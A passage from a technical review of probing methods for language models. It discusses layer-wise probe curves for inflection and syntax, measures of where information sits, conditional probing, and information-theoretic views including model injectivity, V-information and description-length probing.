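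This helps explain why Dang and colleagues found level curves in English, where the tasks were noun number and verb tense. An English noun's spelling usually shows its number, so a probe can be accurate from the first layer. But this can't be the whole explanation, because their Basque curve was also level, even though one of the two Basque tasks required distinguishing 11 cases.

A left-to-right model is also limited because its representation of a word can't draw on the words that come after it. Acs and colleagues used Shapley values, which divide the credit for a correct prediction among the positions in the sentence, to find where the information came from. When the task was to identify the case of a Hindi noun, 67.7 percent of the credit went to the word after the noun, compared with an average of 10.4 percent across all tasks. Hindi nouns take the oblique case only when followed by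 a postposition, the equivalent of an English preposition.

mBERT can use that later word because its attention runs in both directions. In Llama, the noun's hidden state never receives anything from later words, at any layer. The same is true of the sentence *I read your letter yesterday*, where *read* is ambiguous until *yesterday* settles it. A probe on *read* in a left-to-right model could still guess the tense from what usually follows, but it would do worse than one on a masked model. The failure wouldn't mean that the model doesn't know the tense by the end of the sentence. This restriction is probably mild for most tasks, because Acs and colleagues found that the preceding context tends to matter more than the following one.

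The tokenizer also affects the start of the curve. ByT5's curves rise steeply after the starting vectors, by about 33 points in Turkish, while mT5's rise less. Dang and colleagues suggest that character-level models need more layers to capture inflection. But a simpler reason for the rise in the first step is that they used the state of the last character. Its starting vector identifies only a single letter, and attention can't bring in the rest of the word until the first layer.

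Some of the differences between languages are harder to believe. At the last layer of mT5, the MLP probe scored 71.9 percent on French and 61.3 percent on Russian, far below fastText's 93.0 and 79.2. Dang and colleagues conclude that context seems to make inflection harder to access in these two languages. But Li and Subramani report at least 90 percent for French and Russian inflection. In Acs and colleagues' study, none of the French or Russian tasks is among the ten hardest, so the average for mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa was at least 72.8 percent on each.

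A technical fault in some of the runs seems at least as likely. On Hindi gender, mT5's accuracy was apparently below 25 percent. The task has two classes, and the dataset limits their imbalance to 3 to 1, so even a probe that always predicted the rarer class should score about 25 percent. A lower score requires systematic errors, which could occur if, for example, the training and test sets number the labels differently.

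Dang and colleagues also contrast their results with earlier work on translation systems and ELMo, which found inflection easiest to read in the first layer. Part of this disagreement may come from how layers are counted, since ELMo has only two recurrent layers and its first is halfway through the network.

### Part of speech, dependencies and whole sentences

Starace and colleagues trained MLP probes to label parts of speech, and for English these were about as accurate on XLM-RoBERTa as on RoBERTa. Their probes for the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, such as subject or object, were 90.9 percent accurate on RoBERTa and 91.4 percent on XLM-RoBERTa. On both tasks, scores for Italian and Greek were 2 to 4 points higher than for English. These results agree with the general finding that grammar is easy to read from language models, but without a linear probe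 we can't tell in what form the models hold it.

For the rest of their experiments, Starace and colleagues used layer 3 for both tasks in RoBERTa, layer 9 for most tasks in XLM-RoBERTa, and layer 12 for Greek part of speech. Among the most accurate combinations of layer and pooling method, they chose the one whose accuracy fell furthest when they subtracted a category's average vector from the hidden states. A different criterion could have selected other layers, so the difference between layers 3 and 9 isn't good evidence that multilingual models process grammar later.

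Nearly all of these results come from models released between 2018 and 2021. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo families. They trained linear probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 50,000 ordinary sentences and damaged copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. They tested the probes on sentences that linguists had written or judged, so the probes are unlikely to have succeeded by detecting the artificial damage.

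The middle layers generally worked best. Probe performance is bound to rise over the first layers because the probe reads the last token of the sentence, usually a full stop. In Llama, a full stop has the same starting vector whether or not the sentence before it is grammatical, so a probe on that vector can't do better than chance. The decline in the later layers is more informative. One possible reason for it is that the final layers predict how the next sentence begins, and whether the last one was grammatical may matter little for that.

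The probes separated grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences better than the probabilities the model assigned to them. The probes were worse at separating plausible from implausible sentences, so they weren't just measuring how likely a sentence was. Probes trained on English also worked to some extent in other languages. For Gemma 2 9B, their AUC was 0.83 in Swedish and 0.67 in Chinese, compared with 0.66 and 0.58 for sentence probability.

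Wang and colleagues didn't train nonlinear probes, so their results can't show whether an MLP would have found more. But a linear probe's success is more informative here than for inflection. If the final hidden state encoded only the subject's number and the verb's number, detecting an agreement error such as *the key to the cabinets are* would be an XOR problem, which a linear probe can't solve. To the extent that the linear probes do detect such errors, the model must already have compared the two numbers.

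## Does a layer curve show whether information is concentrated or distributed?

Li and Subramani's probes predict inflection about equally well at every layer. Every layer may help compute inflection, or one early layer may compute it and the later layers leave it unchanged. The curve can't show which is happening, because researchers train a new probe at each layer, and each probe can use a different part of the activations.

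### Three ways to produce a level curve

Suppose layer 3 adds a vector a to the hidden state of every past-tense verb. If later layers don't remove a, a probe can still find it at layer 30, and the curve stays level from layer 3 onwards although only layer 3 added information about tense. Later layers might instead cancel part of a and write it again, or cancel it entirely and mark past tense with a different vector, b. A new probe at each layer would learn whichever vector was there and score about the same.

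In a model like Llama, where the hidden state is a plain sum, a linear probe's score splits into one term per layer:

w·h(ℓ) = w·h(0) + w·u(1) + … + w·u(ℓ)

Here w is the probe's weight vector for one class and u(k) is everything that layer k adds. We can average each term separately for past-tense and present-tense verbs. If later layers pass the signal on unchanged, only layer 3's term differs between the two groups. If they cancel and rewrite it, some later terms move the score in the wrong direction and others move it back. The split is not exact for BERT, which rescales the running sum after each addition, and it doesn't work for MLP probes because the ReLU is nonlinear.

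### Training at one layer and testing at another

A more common way to compare codes is to train a probe in one place and test it, unchanged, in another. *Under the Hood* (2018) trained a separate classifier for subject-verb agreement information at each time step of a recurrent language model, then tested each one at all the other steps. If the network holds the information in a stable form, a classifier trained at one step should work at others, and the same reasoning applies to layers.

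Good transfer between two layers shows that they share at least part of a code, but that part may encode the word's identity rather than its tense, so the test words should be absent from training. Poor transfer is harder to interpret because the layers may still share part of a code. If layer 5 marks tense in two coordinates, a probe trained there will use both. If, at layer 20, one of those coordinates holds large values that encode something else, the probe fails even though the other coordinate still marks tense as before.

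Training one probe on several layers at once would not solve the problem. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) shows why, using nouns and verbs instead of layers. In a lower layer of BERT, number probes trained on verbs were systematically wrong on nouns, and vice versa. Yet a single linear classifier trained on both categories could separate singular from plural in both. If nouns encode number along direction a and verbs along direction b, a probe with weights a + b can detect number in both, provided the two signals don't interfere. A probe can therefore succeed on pooled data even when nouns and verbs encode number differently.

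*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) tests probes trained on each layer at every other layer, though the probes predict a model's preferences rather than grammar. Probes trained on any layer after about the 26th predicted well at the other layers in that range, but probes transferred poorly between the early and late halves. A curve of accuracies for probes trained and tested on the same layer would not have shown this division.

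For grammar, Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026), in *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, tested whether linear probes for Greek word order transfer between layers. Greek marks subjects and objects with case endings, so a relative clause can put its subject before or after the verb without changing its meaning. Zacharopoulos and colleagues trained the probes to tell the usual subject-first order from the verb-first order in three Greek-tuned models based on Llama 3.1 8B. Probes from roughly layers 5 to 19 worked across much of that range. But a probe trained on layers 20 to 31 ranked sentences worse than chance in early layers and classified 99.3 percent of the verb-first sentences as subject-first. They conclude that late layers recode word order towards the usual form.

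The 99.3 percent figure is weaker evidence of a reversal than it looks. The same probe classified 98.0 percent of the subject-first sentences as subject-first, so it gave nearly every sentence the same answer and was right 49.3 percent of the time. That could happen if its inputs merely had different typical values in early layers. The better evidence is that AUC, which doesn't depend on the probe's threshold, fell below 0.5, and that the probes' weights changed sign around layer 22.

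However, these probes received only four numbers per sentence instead of the full hidden states: the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the activations after the start of the relative clause. A reversal could occur just because verb-first sentences have higher variance in early layers and lower variance in late ones. The main experiment also used only 128 sentences, although a set of 1,024 gave the same pattern. Anyone who already has a probe for every layer could apply the test to inflection, using full hidden states, with little extra work.

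### Four measures of location

Researchers have several ways to summarise a property's depth in one number. A(ℓ) is the accuracy of a probe on layer ℓ alone, and C(ℓ) is the score of a probe that can use all layers from 0 to ℓ.

| Measure | Formula | What it locates |
|---|---|---|
| Peak layer | the ℓ with the highest A(ℓ) | the best single layer to read from |
| Centre of gravity | Σ ℓ·s(ℓ) | the average layer a probe draws on |
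| Expected layer | Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), with Δ(ℓ) = C(ℓ) − C(ℓ−1) | the average layer at which scores improve |
| Conditional performance | Perf([B; h(ℓ)]) − Perf([B; 0]) | what layer ℓ adds to a baseline B |

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* introduced its own versions of the centre of gravity and the expected layer. For the centre of gravity, the probe receives a weighted sum of all layers, and s(ℓ) is the weight it learns for layer ℓ. The weights are positive and add up to 1.

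In the following invented example, the measures disagree about where a property is.

| Layer | A(ℓ) | C(ℓ) | Gain Δ(ℓ) | Learned weight s(ℓ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | – | 0.05 |
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 84 | 85 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 86 | 87 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 85 | 87 | 0 | 0.25 |

Accuracy peaks at layer 3, making it the best single layer to read from, but the largest gain comes at layer 1. The expected layer is (20 + 10 + 6 + 0)/27, or 1.3, and the centre of gravity is 2.55. The gains exclude the 60 percent accuracy available before the first layer. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, propose measuring each layer's gain over the previous one because the best-scoring layer doesn't show where information emerges.

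The average layer, or centre of gravity, doesn't measure concentration either. A probe that puts half its weight on layer 0 and half on layer 24 has the same average as one that puts all its weight on layer 12. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* also reports how far the weights are from uniform, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. With n layers and weight s(ℓ) on layer ℓ, this is Σ s(ℓ) log(n·s(ℓ)). It is 0 when all layers have equal weight and log n when one layer has all the weight.

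Layer gains and probe weights can give different answers when later layers only carry a signal forward. If layer 1 makes a property fully readable and no later layer changes it, all the gain falls on layer 1, so the property looks concentrated. But the probe can read the property equally well from any layer from 1 upwards. If its weights start out equal, training tends to change them little, so the property looks distributed. Both results are correct, because gains show where the property became readable and weights show which layers the probe used to read it.

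### Separating a layer's contribution from the word itself

Conditional probing measures what a layer adds to a baseline, such as the starting vector. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) train one probe on the baseline and the hidden state together, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the hidden state. They then subtract the second probe's score from the first's.

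Suppose that 900 of 1,000 words have only one possible part of speech, and the other 100 are equally likely to have either of two. A probe on the starting vectors gets 950 right, or 95 percent. A deeper layer encodes the correct answer for the 100 ambiguous words but has lost all information about the other 900, and guessing the most common tag for those gets 180 right. A probe on that layer alone scores 28 percent, 67 points below the starting vectors. A probe on both together gets every word right, so the layer's contribution under conditional probing is 5 points, the gain over the starting vectors alone.

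Hewitt and colleagues used this method to revisit Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's two layers. Hewitt and Liang had suspected that the first layer did better on part of speech because it makes words easier to identify. The figures below are in bits. A gain of one bit means that, on average, the probe gives the correct answer twice the probability.

| Property | Layer 1 minus baseline | Layer 2 minus baseline | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
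|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Conditioning halves the first layer's advantage on part of speech, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. In RoBERTa, too, part-of-speech information that the starting vectors lack stays readable much deeper than the ordinary curve suggests, and only the information already in the starting vectors fades.

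The ELMo differences are small enough that estimation error could matter. A probe that receives both vectors can do anything a probe on the hidden state alone can, so the conditional figure should never be lower than the hidden-state figure, but for sentiment in layer 1 it is lower by 0.01 bits. The sentiment task uses a different dataset, so the error on part of speech may be smaller.

If lexeme probes were conditioned on the starting vector, later layers would add little information about most unsplit words. The results would therefore show how context resolves ambiguous and split words instead of how well each layer preserves a word's identity.

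### Does BERT process language in a fixed order?

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* makes the best-known claim based on measures of location. It reports that BERT's layers follow the order of a traditional language-processing system: part of speech first, then parsing, named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which phrases refer to the same thing).

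This claim was about averages, and individual sentences can depart from it. In a sentence beginning *he smoked toronto in the playoffs*, the probes' predictions of Toronto's semantic role settled by layer 2 or 3. Their predictions of its entity type changed from a place to an organisation (the team) only in layers 3 to 7, although the average order puts named entities before semantic roles.

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested the claim statistically. Across the eight tasks, the expected layer correlated strongly with the traditional order (r = 0.933), but the centre of gravity did not (r = 0.319, p = 0.44). The unevenness of each task's gains also correlated strongly with the order, but negatively (r = −0.869), so tasks with a later expected layer tended to have more evenly spread gains.

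Spreading gains across more layers raises the expected layer even if the largest gain stays in the same place. In a 24-layer model, even gains give an expected layer of 12.5. A task that makes 80 percent of its gain at layer 1 and spreads the rest evenly over the other 23 layers has an expected layer of 3.4. If it makes only half of its gain at layer 1, its expected layer is 7. In the published results, the gains peak in the first four layers for every task, and in the first layer for six of the eight. Niu and colleagues conclude that the data fit the pipeline no better than a model in which all kinds of information run through the layers in parallel, with semantic information more evenly spread.

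They also point out that scores often fell when a probe gained access to another layer, even though the probe had lost no information. These negative gains can make the expected layer meaningless. For example, a gain of 10 points at layer 1 and a loss of 2 at layer 10 would give an expected layer of (10 − 20)/8, or −1.25.

Peak layers gave little support to the pipeline either. Niu and colleagues re-examined a 2019 study by Jawahar and colleagues, who had placed surface information at the bottom of BERT, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. Pairing each of the study's three syntactic tasks with each of its five semantic tasks gives 15 pairs. The semantic task peaks at a higher layer in eight pairs and at a lower layer in three, with four ties. Many of these peaks may also be due to chance. On the tense task, accuracy varied by only 0.3 points between layers 6 and 11. With 10,000 test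 sentences and accuracy around 90 percent, the standard error of a single score would be about as large.

To see how stable such locations are, they built a probe called GridLoc, which learns separate weights over layers and tokens for each sentence, and trained it from 20 random starts. The layer with the most weight varied a lot between sentences, most of all for tense, where its standard deviation was 2.4 layers in BERT Base. It also varied between random starts. The token with the most weight varied much less. For tense, it was usually the verb or the piece that carries the verb's ending, such as *ed*. One explanation is that many layers carry the same readable information about tense, so the probe can use any of them, whereas few tokens carry it.

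The order of tasks across layers also depends on the choice of examples. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, grouped examples by context length, the span of text a probe needs for its answer. Within every length range, dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities, but comparing long dependencies with short named entities reversed the order. Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven tasks by varying the mix of lengths. Context length therefore can't explain the order entirely, but it can change it a lot.

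Language models may not capture morphology in their early layers. *Decoding Probing* (2024) compared grammatical sentences with minimally different ungrammatical ones and found that models capture morphological features in later layers than purely syntactic features. Acs and colleagues' inflection curves suggest the same.

### Spread over layers and spread over coordinates

None of the measures of depth shows how many of a layer's coordinates are involved in encoding a property. A property can be readable at every layer but occupy only one coordinate in each, or it can involve all the coordinates of the one layer where it is readable. Intrinsic probing looks for the smallest set of coordinates from which a probe can read the property.

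*Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (2020) defines the task as choosing the k coordinates that give held-out labels the highest log-likelihood. There are about 10⁷⁹ ways to choose 50 of BERT's 768 coordinates, so it uses a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the coordinate that works best with those already chosen. Training a new probe for each candidate would require 37,175 probes to choose 50 coordinates. The study instead uses one probe that fits a normal distribution to each class and can drop coordinates without retraining. Across 36 languages, it found that a few coordinates were enough to read most morphological and syntactic attributes reliably, and that fastText concentrated these attributes in fewer coordinates than BERT did.

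The normal distribution doesn't suit every coordinate. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) notes that adding a coordinate to the probe that assumes this distribution sometimes lowers the estimated information, although the true amount can't fall. The paper's own probes, which share one set of weights across all subsets of coordinates, generally did better than the older method of ranking coordinates by a linear probe's weights. Correlated coordinates can distort that ranking.

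*Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) selected coordinates for each grammatical feature, layer and language, then measured how much they overlapped across 13 languages. Comparing layers in the same way would show whether a feature stays in the same coordinates as depth increases. The overlap needs a chance baseline, because two random sets of 50 coordinates out of 1,000 share 2.5 on average.

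Even if a greedy search selects only a few coordinates, others may also encode the property. If 300 coordinates each carried a copy of tense, the search would pick one, and adding more wouldn't improve the probe. Repeating the search without the chosen coordinates would reveal the copies.

A large set of coordinates doesn't prove that the code is complicated, either. *CausalGym* (2024) infers from the linear representation hypothesis that linguistic alternations should lie in linear subspaces, and even a one-dimensional subspace can involve all 768 coordinates. Counting the directions a probe uses is no better as a test of concentration, because the count depends partly on the number of classes. A linear probe for eight inflections compares eight scores, so it uses at most seven directions. If it succeeds, seven directions are enough to distinguish the inflections, however the model arranges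 the rest of its information.

*What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024) models the distances between hidden states instead of examining single coordinates. It estimates how much a difference in tense or gender increases the distance between two hidden states. Rotating all the hidden states would leave ordinary distances unchanged, so the result needn't depend on the choice of axes.

### What the accuracy gap adds

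The accuracy gap between linear and nonlinear probes describes the form in which one layer holds a property. If the gap is zero at every layer, linear probes can read the property throughout, but the model may still have carried it from layer to layer, rebuilt it or recoded it. The property may also occupy one coordinate or all of them.

An MLP probe can outperform a linear probe because the two read different layers. Li and colleagues gave their MLP probe a learned mixture of GPT-2's 12 layers but gave their linear probe only the last one. The MLP was more accurate at identifying phrase types (82.1 versus 71.3 percent) and parts of speech (94.0 versus 89.6 percent). Both properties may have been easier to read from earlier layers, so these differences don't show that GPT-2 holds either one nonlinearly.

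A genuine gap helps in choosing how to search for coordinates. If a layer holds tense as the XOR of two coordinates, a search with linear probes will find neither. A greedy search with MLP probes can miss them too, because it adds one coordinate at a time and neither predicts tense alone. Testing every pair of BERT's 768 coordinates would find them but would take 294,528 probes.

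## Can a layer lose information, or only make it harder to read?

In the models that Li and Subramani tested, lexeme probes become less accurate in deeper layers. For left-to-right models such as Llama, this probably means that the word becomes harder to read, not that the layers discard part of its identity. Theory and experiments both suggest that a word's hidden state still determines the word after the last layer.

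### Mutual information and the data-processing inequality

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let T be a grammatical property and R a hidden state. The uncertainty about T is its entropy, measured in bits, and the mutual information is the part of it that R removes:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T | R) is the average entropy of T that remains when R is known. Suppose *read* is past tense half the time, so H(T) is 1 bit. If the hidden state always makes one tense 90 percent likely, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

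The data-processing inequality states that no computation on R can add information about T. For any function f,

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; f(R))

A language model computes its hidden states from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. If the model never gives two different sentences the same hidden states, we can in principle recover the sentence from them, so they contain just as much information about grammar as the sentence.

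Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, apply this to BERT by assuming that it never produces the same hidden state for two different sentences or positions. Under that assumption, its hidden states contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself, so measuring that information would reveal something about English but nothing about BERT.

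### Why the strongest probe gives the best estimate

We can't calculate H(T | R) directly, because it depends on the true probabilities p, which are unknown. A probe provides an upper limit. Its cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability q it gives the correct label, is

H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + average KL(p ‖ q)

The KL divergence measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. The entropy of T minus the probe's cross-entropy, H(T) − H_q(T | R), therefore never exceeds the mutual information, apart from sampling error. The probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the closest estimate of the mutual information, regardless of the probe's size, which is why Pimentel and colleagues object to penalising strong probes.

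They estimated how much information multilingual BERT contains about part of speech in 11 languages. For each estimate they trained 50 MLPs with different settings and kept the one that did best on validation data. They did the same for fastText's fixed word vectors. These are four of the results, in bits:

| Language | Training words | Entropy of part of speech | Left after BERT probe | Left after fastText probe |
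|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

For English, BERT's hidden states contain at least 3.61 − 0.23 = 3.38 bits. fastText did better than BERT in Finnish, Turkish and four other languages, although the difference was close to zero in one of them. But if every BERT state is unique, BERT must contain at least as much information as fastText, because the state determines the word and the word determines its fastText vector.

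Pimentel and colleagues attribute the contradiction to limited training data, from which a probe can't learn to recover every word. The result from even the best of 50 MLPs therefore showed only how much a probe could learn to extract from a certain number of examples, which was less than the total information in BERT's hidden states. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that future research should focus on ease of extraction, but they don't define it.

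### Can two prompts produce the same hidden state?

The uniqueness assumption seems plausible, since there are infinitely many possible vectors for each sentence. But many parts of a transformer can give different inputs the same output. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this almost never makes two prompts collide. Their theorem has four conditions:

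- The model is a left-to-right transformer with a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and at least one attention head per layer.
- Its components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. The activation functions tanh and GELU qualify, but ReLU doesn't.
- Its initial weights come at random from a distribution with a density, such as a normal distribution.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

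Under these conditions, any two different prompts have different final hidden states at their last tokens, with probability 1.

The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their last hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero (a curve in a plane, for example, has zero area). Finding one choice of weights that gives the prompts different last hidden states rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token, this can be done by setting the weights to switch off everything except the starting vectors. If they differ only in earlier tokens, an attention head can copy the first mismatched token to the last position.

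Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same representation. Because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair shares a representation is also zero. Gradient descent doesn't change this, because a step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it into a set of measure zero.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that a transformer is invertible only for the restricted set of inputs it actually receives, not for arbitrary input vectors. This explains how non-invertible parts can form an invertible whole. Similarly, squaring gives 2 and −2 the same result, but it gives every positive whole number a different one.

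Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in trained models. They compared the last hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last, far above their collision threshold of 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each. None of the resulting 343 billion pairs per model collided.

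### Recovering a prompt from its hidden states

The same paper introduces SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the hidden states of all its tokens at one layer. It needs the model's weights. To find the first token, it runs candidates from the vocabulary through the model up to that layer and keeps the one whose hidden state matches. It then keeps that token in place and finds the second the same way, and so on. Gradients help it choose which candidates to try first.

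On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, taking an average of 28 seconds each. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) studied a different search method on GPT-2's last layer and also concluded that that layer's hidden states are as sensitive as the original text.

SIPIT is a much more powerful decoder than any ordinary probe because it reruns the language model for every candidate. Its success shows that the last layer still distinguishes tokens, but does not show that a weighted sum or a 64-unit MLP could tell them apart. SIPIT also uses more than the last token's state, although the theorem implies that this state alone determines the prompt in principle. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from that state to future work.

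### What this means for words in late layers

The theorem is about the last token, but in a left-to-right model it also covers the mid-sentence words that probes often read, because a token's hidden state doesn't depend on later tokens. The state for *walked* in *she walked home* is the same as if the prompt had ended at *walked*. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) applies the argument to the last token's state at any layer.

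If the theorem holds for a model like Pythia 6.9B, every hidden state after the first layer determines the word and everything before it. The mutual information between the hidden state and the lexeme is then the same at all these layers. Yet the MLP probe becomes much less accurate on lexemes in Pythia's deeper layers. This drop in accuracy must then occur because the lexeme becomes harder for this probe to read with this much training data.

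The same conclusion also follows without the theorem. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* found that linear probes got worse at identifying the input token in the middle layers, then improved, then got worse again near the end. In a left-to-right model, information about a token can reach its later states only through its own earlier states, since attention otherwise draws only on the tokens before it. By the data-processing inequality, a later layer can't recover this information if a middle layer has lost it. Unless the improvement came entirely from clues in the preceding words, the information was still there during the dip.

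These arguments have several limits, the first of which concerns how models are trained. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* extends the theorem to Adam, a common optimiser, but not to gradient clipping or low-precision updates, which are also common. The theorem doesn't cover BERT, because BERT's attention runs in both directions. For most models that researchers probe, the evidence is therefore the collision tests plus a theorem about an idealised version of their training.

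The second limit is numerical precision. A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B with 16 bits per coordinate has 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. Choosing one of about 128,000 tokens takes 17 bits, so there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible hidden states, and some prompts must share a hidden state. A 20-token sentence needs only about 340 bits, so this isn't a serious problem for ordinary probing.

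Rounding or compressing the hidden states may still erase small differences. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT tolerates an error of up to half the distance between the two closest candidates. SIPIT also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with 4-bit weights. But this test used rounded weights, not rounded hidden states, so it doesn't show how coarsely one could store the states.

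The third limit is the most important for grammar. Nikolaou and colleagues write that missing information isn't the cause when probes fail, but this holds only for information about the prompt up to the token in question. In *I read your letter yesterday*, Llama's hidden state for *read* lacks *yesterday*, the later word that settles the tense.

Comparing a probe's performance with the best performance possible from the text would help answer this question. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes such a ceiling based on the full input, but for a left-to-right model, the ceiling should use only the words up to the token being probed.

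### Information relative to a family of probes

Mutual information doesn't distinguish between an encrypted message and its plain text, because unlimited computation could turn one into the other. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to motivate V-information, which depends on what a predictor can compute. First choose a family V of predictors, such as all linear softmax probes. Then define

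H_V(T | R) = the lowest cross-entropy that predictors in V can approach when given R

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

where H_V(T) is the lowest cross-entropy without R. The family must allow predictors to ignore R, which a softmax probe with a constant for each class can do by setting its weights to zero. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information.

In the XOR example, where two coordinates have the same sign for past tense and opposite signs for present, the mutual information between the coordinates and tense is 1 bit. V-information is also 1 bit for MLPs with two ReLU units and constants, but 0 for linear probes. If the next layer writes the product of the two coordinates into a third, V-information for linear probes rises from 0 to 1 bit, while mutual information stays the same. The data-processing inequality doesn't apply to V-information, so a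 layer can create or destroy usable information without changing the mutual information.

The gap between a linear and an MLP probe, measured in bits, is then

I_MLP(R → T) − I_linear(R → T) = H_linear(T | R) − H_MLP(T | R)

The gap measures how much more information the MLP family can use than the linear family. The terms without R cancel if both families can produce any constant prediction, and the gap is never negative if the MLP family includes every linear probe. Neither family's amount has to equal the total information in the layer.

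We can't calculate this gap from Li and Subramani's results, partly because they used ridge regression. Xu and colleagues show that for linear least-squares predictors, V-information amounts to the variance explained. The MLP probe's class probabilities are scored by cross-entropy, which is a different quantity, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

The gains in bits that Hewitt and colleagues reported for ELMo's layers are a conditional form of V-information:

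I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R)

where B is the starting vector.

V-information is easier to estimate than mutual information, but the estimates are less certain for large families of predictors. Xu and colleagues prove an error bound that is larger for families that can fit random labels better, so we should trust the linear estimate more than the MLP estimate from the same data. For a fixed family, the bound typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. V-information also assumes we use the best predictor in the family, regardless of how many examples it takes to find it.

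### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, treat probing as data compression to account for how hard the labels are to learn. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels. If a probe can learn the labels from a few examples, Alice needs few bits to send them to Bob.

In their online code, Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both of them train the same probe on these labels, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

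L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ qᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their hidden states)

where qᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. Suppose 1,000 words have eight possible labels, and Alice sends blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The first block costs 300 bits. If the next two cost 0.3 and 0.2 bits per word, the total is 520 bits. At another layer they might cost 1.5 and 0.2 bits per word, for a total of 1,000. The final probes are equally good, but the second layer took much more data to learn from.

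Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo with an MLP that had two hidden layers. Each cell below gives the result for part of speech first, then the result for a control task with random labels. Code lengths are in units of 1,024 bits.

| Source | Accuracy | Online code length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

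On the starting vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels took 75 percent more bits to send. The probe memorised them only after many examples. For part of speech, the first layer also ranks above the second by code length but below it by selectivity.

The code lengths depended less on chance and on the probe's design than accuracy did. With one random seed, the two layers had accuracies of 97.48 and 97.31. With another, they had 97.38 and 97.48, which reversed their ranking. The code lengths differed clearly between the layers.

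Voita and Titov also used a variational code, in which Alice sends a description of the probe as well:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − average Σ log₂ q_θ(t | r)

Here θ is the probe's weights, α is a distribution over them that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand, and β is the distribution after training. The first term is the number of bits needed to send the weights, so training removes units whose weights take more bits to send than they save on the labels. At ELMo's first layer, a probe that started with 1,000 units in each of its two hidden layers kept 55 and 35 for part of speech, and 272 and 260 for the random labels.

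Voita and Titov's short codes don't prove that a linear probe would also give short ones, because they used only MLPs. One could study the gap by computing an online code for each probe family and comparing their lengths. If a probe gives equal probability to all 7,848 lexemes when it meets a new one, each first occurrence adds about 13 bits to the code, or roughly 100,000 bits in total, at any layer. Differences in code length between layers would still be meaningful, but this fixed amount would make them look smaller when expressed as ratios.

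### Accuracy against complexity

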